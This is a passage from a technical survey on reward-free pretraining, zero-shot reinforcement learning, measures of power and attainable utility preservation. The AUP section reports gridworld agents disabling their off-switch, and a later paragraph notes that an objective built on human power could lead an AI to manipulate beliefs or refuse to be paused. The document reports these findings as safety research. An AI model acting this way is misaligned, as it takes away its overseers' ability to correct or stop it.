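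When nobody knows how likely each goal is, the worst case is a goal that the agent rarely tries. The best policy then ends in every state equally often, and an agent can learn it by practising on goals drawn uniformly. Skills that maximise mutual information can supply these goals. The mutual information between a skill's code and the final state is the entropy of the final state minus its entropy once the code is known. It is highest when all final states are equally likely and each code leads to exactly one of them. To achieve this, the agent must be able to reach every state with certainty, which it can't do for the outcomes in the lotteries.

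The assumption of a fixed exploration policy also matters. With ten possible goals, an agent that picks one at random each time needs ten episodes on average, whereas one that never retries a failed goal needs 5.5. Gupta and colleagues note that MAML fits their assumption because its weights don't change until it sees a reward, and that other learning procedures could do better.

Gupta and colleagues extend the result to tasks that give reward only if the agent reproduces one particular trajectory in full. The best exploration policy is then uniform over trajectories, and the matching skills maximise mutual information between the code and the whole trajectory. They treat these tasks as a harder substitute for ordinary rewards and acknowledge that the resulting bound is generally loose; it can be very loose. In a tree with 4 actions at each of 10 steps, there are about a million trajectories,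 and choosing uniformly among them is the same as acting at random, which requires no pretraining. Ordinary rewards often provide information along the way, and learning to use it is much of what meta-RL is for.

### Tests of self-made tasks

Gupta and colleagues tested their method on a point moving in a plane, a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant". Each had 20 evaluation tasks, which involved reaching a position or running at a given speed. The meta-trained agents learned these tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, from the best DIAYN skill, or from a policy trained to seek novelty. For the point and the cheetah, they soon matched agents that had practised on hand-designed tasks, but for the ant, practising on hand-designed tasks worked better. Hand-designed tasks that didn't match the evaluation tasks often gave worse results than the automatically generated ones.

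A discriminator with random weights also produced useful tasks for the point and ant agents, so some of the benefit comes from practising almost any task in the right environment. The evaluation tasks also resemble the practice tasks, since both reward the agent for reaching a particular kind of state.

In this method, the tasks no longer change once meta-training starts. Jabri, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, update them as the agent improves. Their method, CARML, repeatedly sorts the agent's recent trajectories into clusters and turns each cluster z into a task with the reward

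λ log q(s | z) − log q(s)

where q(s | z) is the estimated probability of state s in that cluster, and q(s) is its probability overall. With λ = 1, the agent gets the usual reward for distinguishable skills. With λ = 0, it simply seeks out rare states. Intermediate values combine the two, which helps because an agent that sees through a camera can otherwise settle on a few easily recognised behaviours.

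Jabri and colleagues tested CARML in a simulated room containing five objects, which the agent saw from its own viewpoint. Given four episodes, or 200 steps, to learn which object to approach, the agent succeeded 71% of the time in a fixed room and 59% of the time when the room's contents varied and the target objects were new. Agents without meta-training needed over a hundred times as many steps to do as well on a single task. But the CARML agent sometimes stopped just short of the object, where the distance-based test reward was already high. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the practice tasks and the test tasks.

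### How the mix of rewards changes the ranking

The lotteries show how much the mismatch can matter. The three "favours" actions lose nothing if one outcome is rewarded, as in (1, 0, 0), and lose 0.1 every time if two outcomes are, as in (1, 1, 0). The three "splits" actions lose 0.3 when one outcome is rewarded and nothing when two are. If a share q of the later rewards are of the two-outcome kind, the average regrets are

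0.1q for the "favours" actions and 0.3(1 − q) for the "splits" actions

so the "favours" actions are the better set unless more than three quarters of the rewards are of that kind. Mutual information doesn't depend on q. The earlier theorem about starting points does justify the choice of skills without q, but it concerns the worst reward, not the average one.

### Maximising the average directly

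Ollivier starts from an explicit prior over rewards and looks for the agent with the highest average return under it. The zero-shot loss is the negative of this average return.

Ollivier proves that, for any way of compressing rewards into task vectors z, the best policy for z is the optimal policy for the mean reward given z. All rewards with the same z share a policy, and because return is linear in the reward, that policy's average return over those rewards equals its return for their mean reward.

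Suppose a lottery agent gives the rewards (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) the same task vector. If they are equally likely, their mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the agent should take "splits A and B", which returns 0.5 under either reward. If (1, 0, 0) is nine times as likely as (0, 1, 0), the mean is (0.9, 0.1, 0), and the agent should take "favours A", which returns 0.73 on average but only 0.1 under (0, 1, 0).

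The agent therefore has no reason to hedge by randomising. Each of its policies can be at a vertex of the occupancy polytope, as mutual-information skills are. Ollivier stresses that this depends on the reward being fully known when the agent computes z. If the agent must learn about the reward as it acts, committing to one guess can be a mistake, and Ollivier suggests meta-RL is probably the better approach.

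### White noise and the case for least squares

The simplest prior Ollivier studies is white noise. Each state's reward is an independent normal variable with mean zero and variance 1/ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the state's share of the data. In the lotteries, the three outcomes are equally common, so the variance is 3. This matches the random rewards used earlier to compare sets of skills. The full set of six actions gave an average return of 1.06 on those rewards.

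Successor-feature agents act on a least-squares fit to the reward, φ · z, and ignore the residual. If the reward is drawn from a white-noise distribution, the residual has mean zero and is independent of the fit. The mean reward given z is therefore φ · z, so among agents with these features, one that optimises the fitted reward has the highest possible average return.

Ollivier also derives what the features themselves should be. Using this report's scaling of returns, the average return is

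average over z of Σ d_z(s) φ(s) · z

where d_z is the occupancy of the policy for z. The task vectors come from a normal distribution whose covariance matrix is the inverse of the matrix C, the average of φφᵀ over the data. To increase the average return, training improves each policy for the reward φ · z, and raises φ · z in the states that the policy visits.

This almost matches a method that Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, had derived from mutual information. Their method, VISR, trains skills that a discriminator can tell apart, but it restricts the discriminator to the form

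log q(z | s) = φ(s) · z, apart from a constant

with φ(s) and z both of length 1. A skill's code is then also a list of reward weights. When a reward arrives, the agent can find the code by regression instead of trying out skills.

The two objectives differ only in normalisation. VISR draws z uniformly from the unit sphere and keeps every feature vector at length 1. In Ollivier's version the features can have any length and the distribution of z adjusts to them, so halving the features doubles the typical z and changes nothing else. Hansen and colleagues chose VISR's discriminator to make the two formulas match, and Ollivier's result gives an average-case reason for that choice. The result doesn't apply to DIAYN, whose discriminator can take any form.

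Hansen and colleagues tested VISR on 57 Atari games, with 250 million steps without rewards followed by 100,000 steps with them. It reached human level on 12 games. On a scale where 100 is human level, the mean score was 109 but the median was only 9, so a few very high scores account for most of the mean. Picking the best of 50 random codes instead of using regression gave a mean of only 64 from the same data. *APS* (2021) identifies inefficient exploration as VISR's main weakness. Ollivier proposes, but doesn't test, estimating each policy's occupancy from a fixed dataset so that the agent wouldn't have to run its policies during training.

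### Why the best feature can ignore most states

A feature can maximise average return and still look like a poor summary of the environment. Suppose an agent can go straight to any of 100 equally common states and stay there, but can keep only one feature. Ollivier shows that under any Gaussian prior, the best feature is positive in one state, negative in another and zero everywhere else. The agent compares the rewards of those two states, goes to the better one and ignores the other 98.

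Under white noise, each reward has a standard deviation of 10, and the better of two such rewards averages 5.6. If an agent instead compares the average rewards of two halves of the states, most of the variation cancels out, and going to a state in the better half returns only 0.8 on average.

Training also pushes features in this direction. The policy for a positive z goes where the feature is highest, and training then raises the feature there, so a small initial advantage keeps growing. A prior that favours smooth rewards doesn't prevent this. The agent still compares two states, but they are further apart, because neighbouring states would have similar rewards.

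The same thing happens in the lotteries. With one feature of a fixed size, the average return under white noise is proportional to the gap between the feature's highest and lowest average values across actions. This gap is largest between two "favours" actions, as with the feature (1, −1, 0). With that feature, the agent takes "favours A" or "favours B", depending on which of the two outcomes has the higher reward, and its return averages 0.68. But when the reward is (0.01, 0, 1), it takes "favours A" and gets a return of 0.11 instead of 0.80.

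### Sparse rewards, mixtures and a penalty for variance

Sparse priors lead to different features. In Ollivier's goal-reaching prior, only one state, chosen at random, has a reward. To find the goal, the agent needs features that differ from state to state, and it can't ignore 98 states out of 100. A smoother prior on rewards can therefore produce less smooth features than a very sparse prior.

The policies must also suit the prior. With the lottery feature (1, −1, 0), the task vector z is positive if only A pays, negative if only B pays and zero if only C pays. An agent trained on these three rewards learns to take "favours C" when z is zero, and gets 0.8 every time, whereas an agent trained for white noise treats z = 0 as a tie between all six actions. The optimality of least squares therefore doesn't extend to sparse priors.

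Ollivier also describes rewards with several random goals and random weights. These rewards approach white noise as the number of goals grows. Because the zero-shot loss is an average over rewards, an agent can train on a mixture of priors by alternating between them. Ollivier expects mixing priors to reduce the overspecialisation, but says it is unclear by how much.

Another remedy is to maximise the mean return while penalising its variance. Under white noise, the return of a fixed policy has variance Σ d(s)²/ρ(s), which is larger for policies that concentrate on few states. The variance is 1.98 for a "favours" action, 1.5 for a "splits" action and 1 for choosing among all six actions at random. With this penalty, an agent can have a reason to randomise.

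### Priors made of random functions

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent on an explicit mixture of rewards. A third are for reaching a random goal, a third are random linear functions of the state, and a third are the outputs of small neural networks with random weights. An encoder learns to compress a sample of states and their rewards into a task vector, which a second network uses to predict the rewards of other states. The encoder then stays fixed while the agent learns a policy for each task vector from an offline dataset. Because the encoder isn't linear, it can represent rewards that aren't weighted sums of a few features.

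The table gives scores out of 100 for this method (FRE), forward-backward representations (FB) and successor features. FRE received 32 labelled states per task, and the other two received 5,120.

| Tasks | FRE | FB | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze, all tasks | 53 | 26 | 12 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Walker, reaching a state | 94 | 58 | 100 |
| Cheetah, reaching a state | 58 | 1 | 0 |
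| Walker, moving at a speed | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| Cheetah, moving at a speed | 20 | 51 | 25 |

FRE did much better than FB at reaching particular states, which its prior explicitly includes, but worse at controlling speed. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the prior, because the methods also used different learning algorithms. Frans and colleagues tested the prior better by training FRE on every subset of the three reward types with the same training budget. The version trained on all three types had the highest total score and was competitive on every kind of task, even though it was trained less on each type. This supports Ollivier's case for mixing priors. Frans and colleagues still call their choice of prior somewhat ad hoc, and they don't know whether a generally best prior exists.

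### Taking practice tasks from behaviour

Most zero-shot agents train on task vectors drawn uniformly from a sphere. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* explains why this can work badly with many features. For a random task vector of length 1, the variance of the return across policies is, on average,

(total variance of the policies' successor features) / d

where d is the number of features. If the total variance is 1, the standard deviation of the return falls from 0.71 with 2 features to 0.07 with 200. Good and bad policies then get nearly the same return, and noise in training can hide the difference. The argument assumes that the total variance stays bounded as d grows. If every added feature contributed as much variance as the existing ones, the average wouldn't fall.

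To fix this, the paper takes a random stretch of a recorded trajectory, adds up its discounted features and rescales the result to length 1. The resulting task vector rewards what the agent did in that stretch, so it lies in a direction in which policies can differ. This change produced the improvement reported earlier, but it also replaces one prior with another. The paper justifies the new prior by arguing that benchmark tasks usually require physically plausible behaviour, which the data are likely to contain. The agent now gets less practice on rewards for things absent from the data.

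### Zero-shot agents as meta-learners

A zero-shot agent that updates its task vector between episodes can adapt to new rewards, as a meta-trained agent does. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a grid of 81 cells, where the agent had six episodes to find the cell with the highest reward. The meta-trained agent handled new rewards well only after training on many reward functions, while the zero-shot agent, in a fixed grid, adapted to them without training on any. But the zero-shot agent failed when its training data came from several grids with different layouts, because it couldn't tell which one it was in.

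Their combined method, MetaBFM, estimates the current environment's dynamics from recent experience and trains on both reward-free tasks and any rewards a designer can supply. Grigsby and colleagues report that it can match supervised meta-RL on rewards like those it trained on and also generalise to others. The dynamics estimate is useful by itself. For a simulated humanoid copying recorded movements, training under many strengths of wind and gravity raised the tracking error from 117 to 133, and adding the estimate lowered it to 122.

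### What no-free-lunch arguments rule out

Gupta and colleagues argue that pretraining for an unknown reward can help even without knowledge of the tasks to come, because the environment stays the same from task to task and the agent can learn about it in advance. They are responding to the possible objection that the no-free-lunch theorems make such pretraining pointless. Those theorems state, roughly, that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems.

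When the rewards in a lottery are drawn from white noise, which favours no outcome over another, an agent that must act before it sees the reward gets an average return of zero whatever it does. If it knows the table of probabilities and sees the reward before acting, it gets 1.06. Some features are better than others even when nothing is known about the task. The feature (1, −1, 0) gives an average return of 0.68, while a constant feature gives zero.

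The argument does apply to states whose rewards the agent hasn't seen. Under white noise, the rewards for A and B give no information about the reward for C. An agent that infers a whole reward function from 32 labelled states therefore depends on having a prior that correctly describes how rewards vary between states. Relatedly, Frans and colleagues reject completely random functions as a prior because no encoder could compress them.

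Jabri and colleagues apply the phrase to the gap between practice tasks and later tasks, which they expect always to exist. The rarer the later rewards were during practice, the more this gap can raise the agent's regret. If no reward is more than K times as likely in use as it was under the prior, the agent's average regret in use is at most K times its average regret under the prior, because regret is never negative. K plays the same role for rewards as the coverage coefficient does for states and actions. Suppose the prior gives two-outcome rewards a total probability of 0.1 and one-outcome rewards 0.9. The three "favours" actions then have an average regret of 0.01. If users want only two-outcome rewards, K is 10 and the average regret rises to 0.1, the most the bound allows.

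## Power as average attainable value over rewards

The best return an agent can achieve for a reward depends on where it starts. An agent locked in an empty room may have no regret under any reward, because nothing it could do would earn more. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses the term attainable utility for the optimal value V\*_R(s), the highest value an agent in state s could get under a reward R. This value depends on the environment and the reward but not on what the agent actually does.

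Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure how much power a state gives an agent by averaging attainable utility over many rewards. The essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* argues that people often use the word this way in everyday speech.

### The definition of POWER

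For a bounded distribution of rewards and a discount factor γ, Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*_R(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over rewards R drawn from the distribution. The optimal value is inside the average, so the agent sees each reward before it chooses a policy.

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. Without the subtraction, a state whose reward is usually high could have a high average optimal value even if the agent must leave it at once and has no choices afterward. Only the first visit is subtracted, so if the agent can stay in s, the rewards for staying still count. When every state's reward has the same distribution, the subtraction lowers every state's average by the same amount and doesn't change their order.

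The discount weights on rewards from the next step onward are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the inverse, (1 − γ)/γ, makes POWER a weighted average of future rewards, which stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

In the six-lottery example, this scaling is the same as dropping the starting state and dividing by γ, as the first table did. Suppose each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The best "favours" action returns 0.1 times the sum of the three rewards plus 0.7 times the largest, which averages 0.15 + 0.525 = 0.675. A "splits" action is better for a quarter of reward functions, which raises the average by 0.006, so POWER at the start is 0.681 for any discount factor. Once the agent reaches an outcome, it has no choices left, so its POWER is the mean reward, 0.5.

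Under the same kind of distribution, an agent that can reach any of n states in one step and stay there has a POWER of n/(n + 1). This is 0.67 for two states, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred, so each extra state adds less than the one before.

### How the discount and the rewards change the ranking

The discount factor can change which of two states has more POWER. Suppose an agent can move directly from one state to either of two permanent outcomes, but from another state it must pass through a corridor before choosing among ten. With independent uniform rewards, the first state has a POWER of 0.67 and the second has 0.5 + 0.41γ. The second state's POWER is therefore lower than the first's at γ = 0.3 (0.62) and higher at γ = 0.9 (0.87).

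The reward distribution can also reverse the ranking of states by POWER. From a reliable state, the agent can reach A or B with certainty but never C. If one of the three outcomes, chosen at random, has a reward of 1, POWER is 0.8 for the lotteries and 0.67 for the reliable state. If only A or B can have the reward, POWER is still 0.8 for the lotteries but 1 for the reliable state.

### What pretraining can add

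POWER assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy for every reward, but a pretrained agent gets only the value of the policies it can produce. Turner and colleagues account for this with a second measure, suboptimal POWER.

 It replaces the optimal policy for each reward with the policy that the agent would actually use. If V_R(s) is the value of that policy, then

suboptimal POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

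For a zero-shot agent starting in s, this is the average return that the zero-shot loss measures, apart from the scaling and the reward at the start. Adding and subtracting V\*_R(s) gives

suboptimal POWER(s) = POWER(s) − ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*_R(s) − V_R(s)]

The last term is the agent's average regret on the same scale. This identity is inferred from the definitions and holds only if the reward distribution, starting state and discount factor are the same throughout. POWER depends only on the environment and the reward distribution, so pretraining can only reduce the regret, not change a state's POWER.

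The table applies this to the lotteries with independent uniform rewards. In each row, the first two numbers add up to 0.681, apart from rounding.

| Actions the agent has kept | Average return | Average regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Favours A" only | 0.500 | 0.181 | 0.8 |
| Three "splits" actions | 0.625 | 0.056 | 0.3 |
| Three "favours" actions | 0.675 | 0.006 | 0.1 |
| All six | 0.681 | 0 | 0 |

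The three "favours" actions, which maximise mutual information, get 99% of the available average, despite their worst regret of 0.1.

An agent that always takes the action "favours A" has the same average return as one already stuck in outcome A. More pretraining would help the first agent, while the second could only have done better by starting somewhere else.

Turner and colleagues illustrate suboptimal POWER with an environment that has an astronomically large number of actions. At the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that explores at random soon finds every final state except the third and fourth. With uniformly distributed rewards and no discounting, its average return is 0.75, compared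 with 0.83 for an agent that knows all five. The left side is more useful to the exploring agent (0.67 against 0.5), although the right side has more POWER (0.75 against 0.67).

### Where channel capacity gives a different answer

Channel capacity, which earlier set the worst-case penalty for adapting, is also a common measure of an agent's control, usually called empowerment. It is the most information that the agent's choices can carry about the resulting states. The six lotteries have a capacity of 0.460 nats, and the state with two reliable outcomes has log 2, or 0.693. POWER with independent uniform rewards reverses this order, at 0.681 for the lotteries and 0.667 for the two reliable outcomes. Capacity falls sharply when outcomes are unreliable, whereas an agent with uncertain rewards may gain more from a third option than it loses through occasional misses.

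Standard empowerment also measures an agent's control over its state a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can miss choices about the route. In an example adapted from Turner and colleagues, an agent passes through one of two rooms and ends in one of two gardens. In one building, each room leads to its own garden. In the other, the agent can reach either garden from either room. In both buildings, the agent can reach two different states in one step and two in two steps, so empowerment is equal at each horizon. But the agent can always combine the better room with the better garden only in the second building. With γ = 0.9 and uniform rewards, POWER is 0.651 in the first building and 0.667 in the second. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories could handle such cases.

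### Objections to POWER

The most obvious difficulty is choosing the reward distribution, since even a dead end has maximal POWER under some distribution. Turner and colleagues respond by considering every way of reassigning rewards among the states. If one state's useful options include a copy of another's (the same pattern of visits with the states relabelled), then for any bounded distribution, at least as many reassignments give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less.

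This helps only when one set of options contains a copy of the other, which is not true of the lotteries and the reliable state. If a single outcome has reward 1, the reliable state is better when that outcome is A or B, and the lotteries are better when it is C. The reliable state is better under two of the three reassignments but has the lower average.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) avoids choosing a distribution over rewards by comparing sets of attainable lotteries directly. One position gives more power than another if its set strictly contains the other's. For rewards on outcomes, the best return from the position with the larger set is then at least as high under every reward, so its POWER is at least as high under every distribution. However, this comparison leaves many pairs of positions unordered. For example, neither the hexagon of the six lotteries nor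 the line between certain A and certain B contains the other.

POWER also assumes that the agent can see the full state. Suppose outcomes A and B trade places in the lottery table in half of all episodes, and the agent can't tell when they have. Each version of the table has a POWER of 0.681, but an agent that must choose without knowing the version can average at most 0.617. Pretraining can't close this gap unless the agent gets a way to tell the versions apart. A fairer measure would take the best value over policies that use only what the agent observes.

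Suboptimal POWER partly answers the objection that real agents aren't optimal, but it requires specifying which policy the agent would produce for each reward. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) address both observability and optimality by studying decision rules that range from optimal to random, including ones that learn from experience. Their results concern which choices agents tend to make, not how to measure a state's value. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the existing theorems don't show that agents would be driven to gain power in the strong sense that arguments about catastrophe require.

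### Preserving attainable utility

Attainable utility can also serve as a constraint on behaviour. When designers give an agent the wrong reward, they can correct it later, but not if the agent has already broken something that the right reward needs. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore penalise actions that change how well the agent could pursue other rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent the reward

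R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Here Qᵢ is the optimal value for the i-th auxiliary reward after taking an action, "nothing" is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary rewards can be random.

The penalty differs from a penalty on lost POWER because it adds up the size of the change for each reward, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. Suppose an action replaces a free choice between A and B with a free choice between C and D. With independent uniform rewards, POWER stays at 0.67, but the size of the change in attainable utility averages 0.27.

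Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each with its own possible side effect. The agent could get a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bump into a person, or disable its off-switch. It could also rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt to break, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The table shows which agents got the best outcome in each grid.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
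|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising only decreases | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The variants show why the penalty is designed as it is. If it is measured against the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes that would have happened anyway, such as the pallet's movement. If it is measured against never having acted, the penalty for rescuing the vase continues until the vase breaks. If only decreases count, the agent isn't penalized for disabling the off-switch, because staying on raises attainable utility.

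The agent without planning disables the switch because the effect of waiting is delayed. After one idle step it could still disable the switch, so the optimal value after idling is almost as high as after disabling it now. With an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on, the difference is 1, although shutdown would reduce the value by 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the setting used. The full AUP agent avoids this by comparing predictions several steps ahead. Planning alone isn't enough, since the agent that uses the starting state as its baseline also plans ahead and still disables the switch.

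Five random auxiliary rewards were enough in the crate grid. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable utilities for different rewards are correlated, because breaking things tends to hinder many goals at once. Five random rewards can more easily miss a smaller loss. If an action removed the three "splits" actions from the lotteries, attainable utility would fall for only a quarter of uniformly random rewards. None of the five would register the loss 24% of the time, and the average penalty would be less than 1% of λ, even though the loss under (1, 1, 0) is 0.1.

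### A larger test in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. It noted that methods such as AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues worked on this problem in a 2020 paper. They rewarded their agent for creating or removing certain cells and separately measured how much it disturbed green cells unrelated to its task.

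The experiments used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random, and a network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the reward. A second network learned the values for this reward over a million steps. The agent then trained on its task with the AUP penalty. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm (PPO) without a penalty.

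| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting state, often prevented more side effects in the three tasks where little changed by itself. But it lowered the task reward, and in the fourth task the agent usually earned nothing. The researchers evaluated agents in the same environments used for training, so these figures don't measure how well the method transfers to new ones.

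More auxiliary rewards didn't help here. Performance was poor with four or eight, which surprised Turner and colleagues. When they compressed the agent's view into more numbers, side effects usually increased, and they suggest that the auxiliary values were harder to learn. They also warn that training a separate network for each auxiliary reward may take a lot of computation.

### Zero-shot estimates of attainable utility

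A zero-shot agent could avoid learning auxiliary values separately for each reward. A forward-backward (FB) agent can estimate action values for any task vector, so one pretrained representation could supply the auxiliary values for thousands of rewards. The AUP experiments predate FB, so they didn't test this combination, but FB's known errors suggest where it could fail.

The representation may leave out the part of the reward that matters. If B ignores outcome C, as in an earlier example, the reward (0, 0, 1) has a task vector of zero. An action that made C unreachable would then get no penalty for that reward, even though attainable utility would fall from 0.8 to 0.

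The agent may also not know how to use an option it is about to destroy. FB estimates the value of the agent's own policies, which corresponds to suboptimal POWER. In the environment with the two hidden actions, an agent that had never found them would estimate no drop in value from losing them, even if a better-trained agent could have used them later.

Small errors matter because the penalty depends on differences between values. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' attainable utilities differ by at most 1 for rewards between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.996, values can reach 250, so a 1% error could be as large as 2.5, which is more than the true effect of a harmless move. Errors that affect the action and doing nothing equally would cancel, but FB tends to overvalue actions missing from its data, and those errors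 would not cancel. Data on irreversible damage may be especially scarce, since collecting it means causing the damage.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps AUP's comparison with doing nothing at each step, and uses values that the agent estimates in imagined situations. It penalises only negative effects, the design choice that led the earlier agent to disable its off-switch.

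### Measuring the power of language models and people

Recent work applies these ideas to agents that may not act optimally. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures the mutual information between a language model's actions and later states, averaged over the states the model encounters. When rewards are uniformly distributed across states, this quantity is a lower bound on the average discounted reward. It therefore provides information about suboptimal POWER without requiring scored tasks, but a low value doesn't mean that the agent would do badly.

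AUP measures what the agent itself could attain, which may not match what the people around it can do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power instead. For each goal that a person might have, they compute C, the discounted probability that the person attains it, using a model of how people with that goal behave. The model can include limited knowledge and mistakes. A person's power is then

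log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over possible goals and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable options. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has a power of log₂ k bits. Unlike POWER, this total doesn't change when someone adds unattainable goals to the list.

Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. If the goals are to reach A, B or C, a perfectly rational person facing the six lotteries can attain each with probability 0.8. Without discounting, this gives 0.94 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit for two reliable outcomes. With ζ = 1, the lotteries would score 1.26 bits and rank above the two reliable outcomes, as they do under POWER. The strength of the preference for reliability can therefore change the ranking, as can the choice of reward distribution.

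Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power using a formula that gives more weight to those with less. Two people who can each attain four goals have more combined power than a pair in which one can attain sixteen and the other only one. The AI system favours actions that raise this combined power over the long run, without trying to learn what anyone currently wants.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) tested an objective of this kind in a small gridworld and considered its likely side effects. These include manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused, when that would increase total human power. The paper calls for independent attempts to make the approach fail before anyone relies on it.

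## Learning capabilities first and specifying the objective later

Reward-free pretraining seems to separate what an agent can do from what someone tells it to do. If the separation were complete, designers could build an agent's abilities first, choose its objective later, and replace the objective whenever they found a mistake in it.

A similar idea appears in work on AI alignment, the problem of getting agents to act as their users intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A reward model learns from the user's feedback, and an agent learns to maximise the reward the model predicts. Engineers can then check whether the reward model or the agent caused a failure. The approach assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging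 an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

In this scheme, the agent learns what the user wants and how to achieve it at the same time, with the user giving feedback during training. With reward-free pretraining, the agent does most of its learning about how to achieve goals at the start, before the user specifies one.

### Constraints that arrive after exploration

One dataset can serve many rewards, including revised ones. Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can also serve constraints. In their setting, each step produces a list r of several numbers, such as fuel use, speed and passenger comfort. The designer wants the expected totals, V, to lie in a convex target set C. The distance from V to C is

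max over θ of [ θ · V − max over x in C of θ · x ]

where θ is any list of weights with length at most 1. Once θ is fixed, the several numbers become a single reward, and reward-free exploration has already prepared the agent for every such reward. The algorithm therefore works as follows:

1. Explore without rewards.
2. Choose weights θ and plan for the reward −θ · r.
3. Run the resulting policy for one episode, and shift θ towards the direction in which the totals miss the target.
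4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The final policy picks one of the policies found along the way at random at the start of each episode.

To minimise a cost subject to constraints, the agent treats the cost as one more number and searches for the lowest value it can reach.

Steps 2 and 3 add about H²/ε² episodes. In the earlier example, with 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.2, that is 2,500 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Exploration with three numbers to control takes about 3 × 10⁸ episodes, so the constraints add almost nothing to the total.

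In the six-lottery example, suppose the reward is (1, 0, 0) and the probability of outcome C must not exceed 0.05. The only single action that qualifies is "splits A and B", which returns 0.5. Tossing a coin between that action and "favours A" also qualifies and returns 0.65. Randomising never beats the best single action when there is only a reward to maximise, but it does here because the constraint cuts off a corner of the hexagon and creates a new one partway along an edge.

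The constraint holds only on average and to within ε. In half of the episodes, this agent takes an action that leads to C with probability 0.1. The policies the agent runs in step 3 may also break the constraint by a wide margin.

### Learning the objective from comparisons

A designer who can't write down a reward function may still be able to say which of two attempts at a task is better. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent finish exploring before people compare any attempts. Their algorithm, REGIME, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The agent first learns a transition model without rewards. It then looks for pairs of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs haven't covered, and runs each pair to get two trajectories. People compare the two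 trajectories in each pair, and the agent fits the weights to their answers and plans with the resulting reward.

In the lotteries, the agent might first compare "favours A" with "favours B", and then "favours C" with "splits A and B", because the first comparison gives little information about C. None of these choices depends on the reward, so any number of people with different objectives can use the same trajectories.

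To interpret the answers, Zhan and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers the first trajectory with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is the first trajectory's total reward minus the second's. If the reward is (1, 0, 0), the person picks A over B 73% of the time.

In a tabular environment, REGIME needs about κ²d²/ε² human comparisons and (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of trajectories, if we ignore the horizon and the sizes of the features and weights. The number of comparisons doesn't depend on the number of states S or actions A. An earlier method by Pacchiano and co-authors needed a human comparison for every pair of trajectories.

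The factor κ measures how little an answer can reveal, and it grows exponentially with the largest total reward. If one trajectory is better by 10 units, people prefer the worse one about 5 times in 100,000. If it is better by 11, they do so about twice in 100,000. Telling these cases apart takes a huge number of answers. By direct calculation, κ is about 5 when total rewards are at most 1 and about 22,000 when they are at most 10. (The published formula doubles the exponent, which would make κ larger still.)

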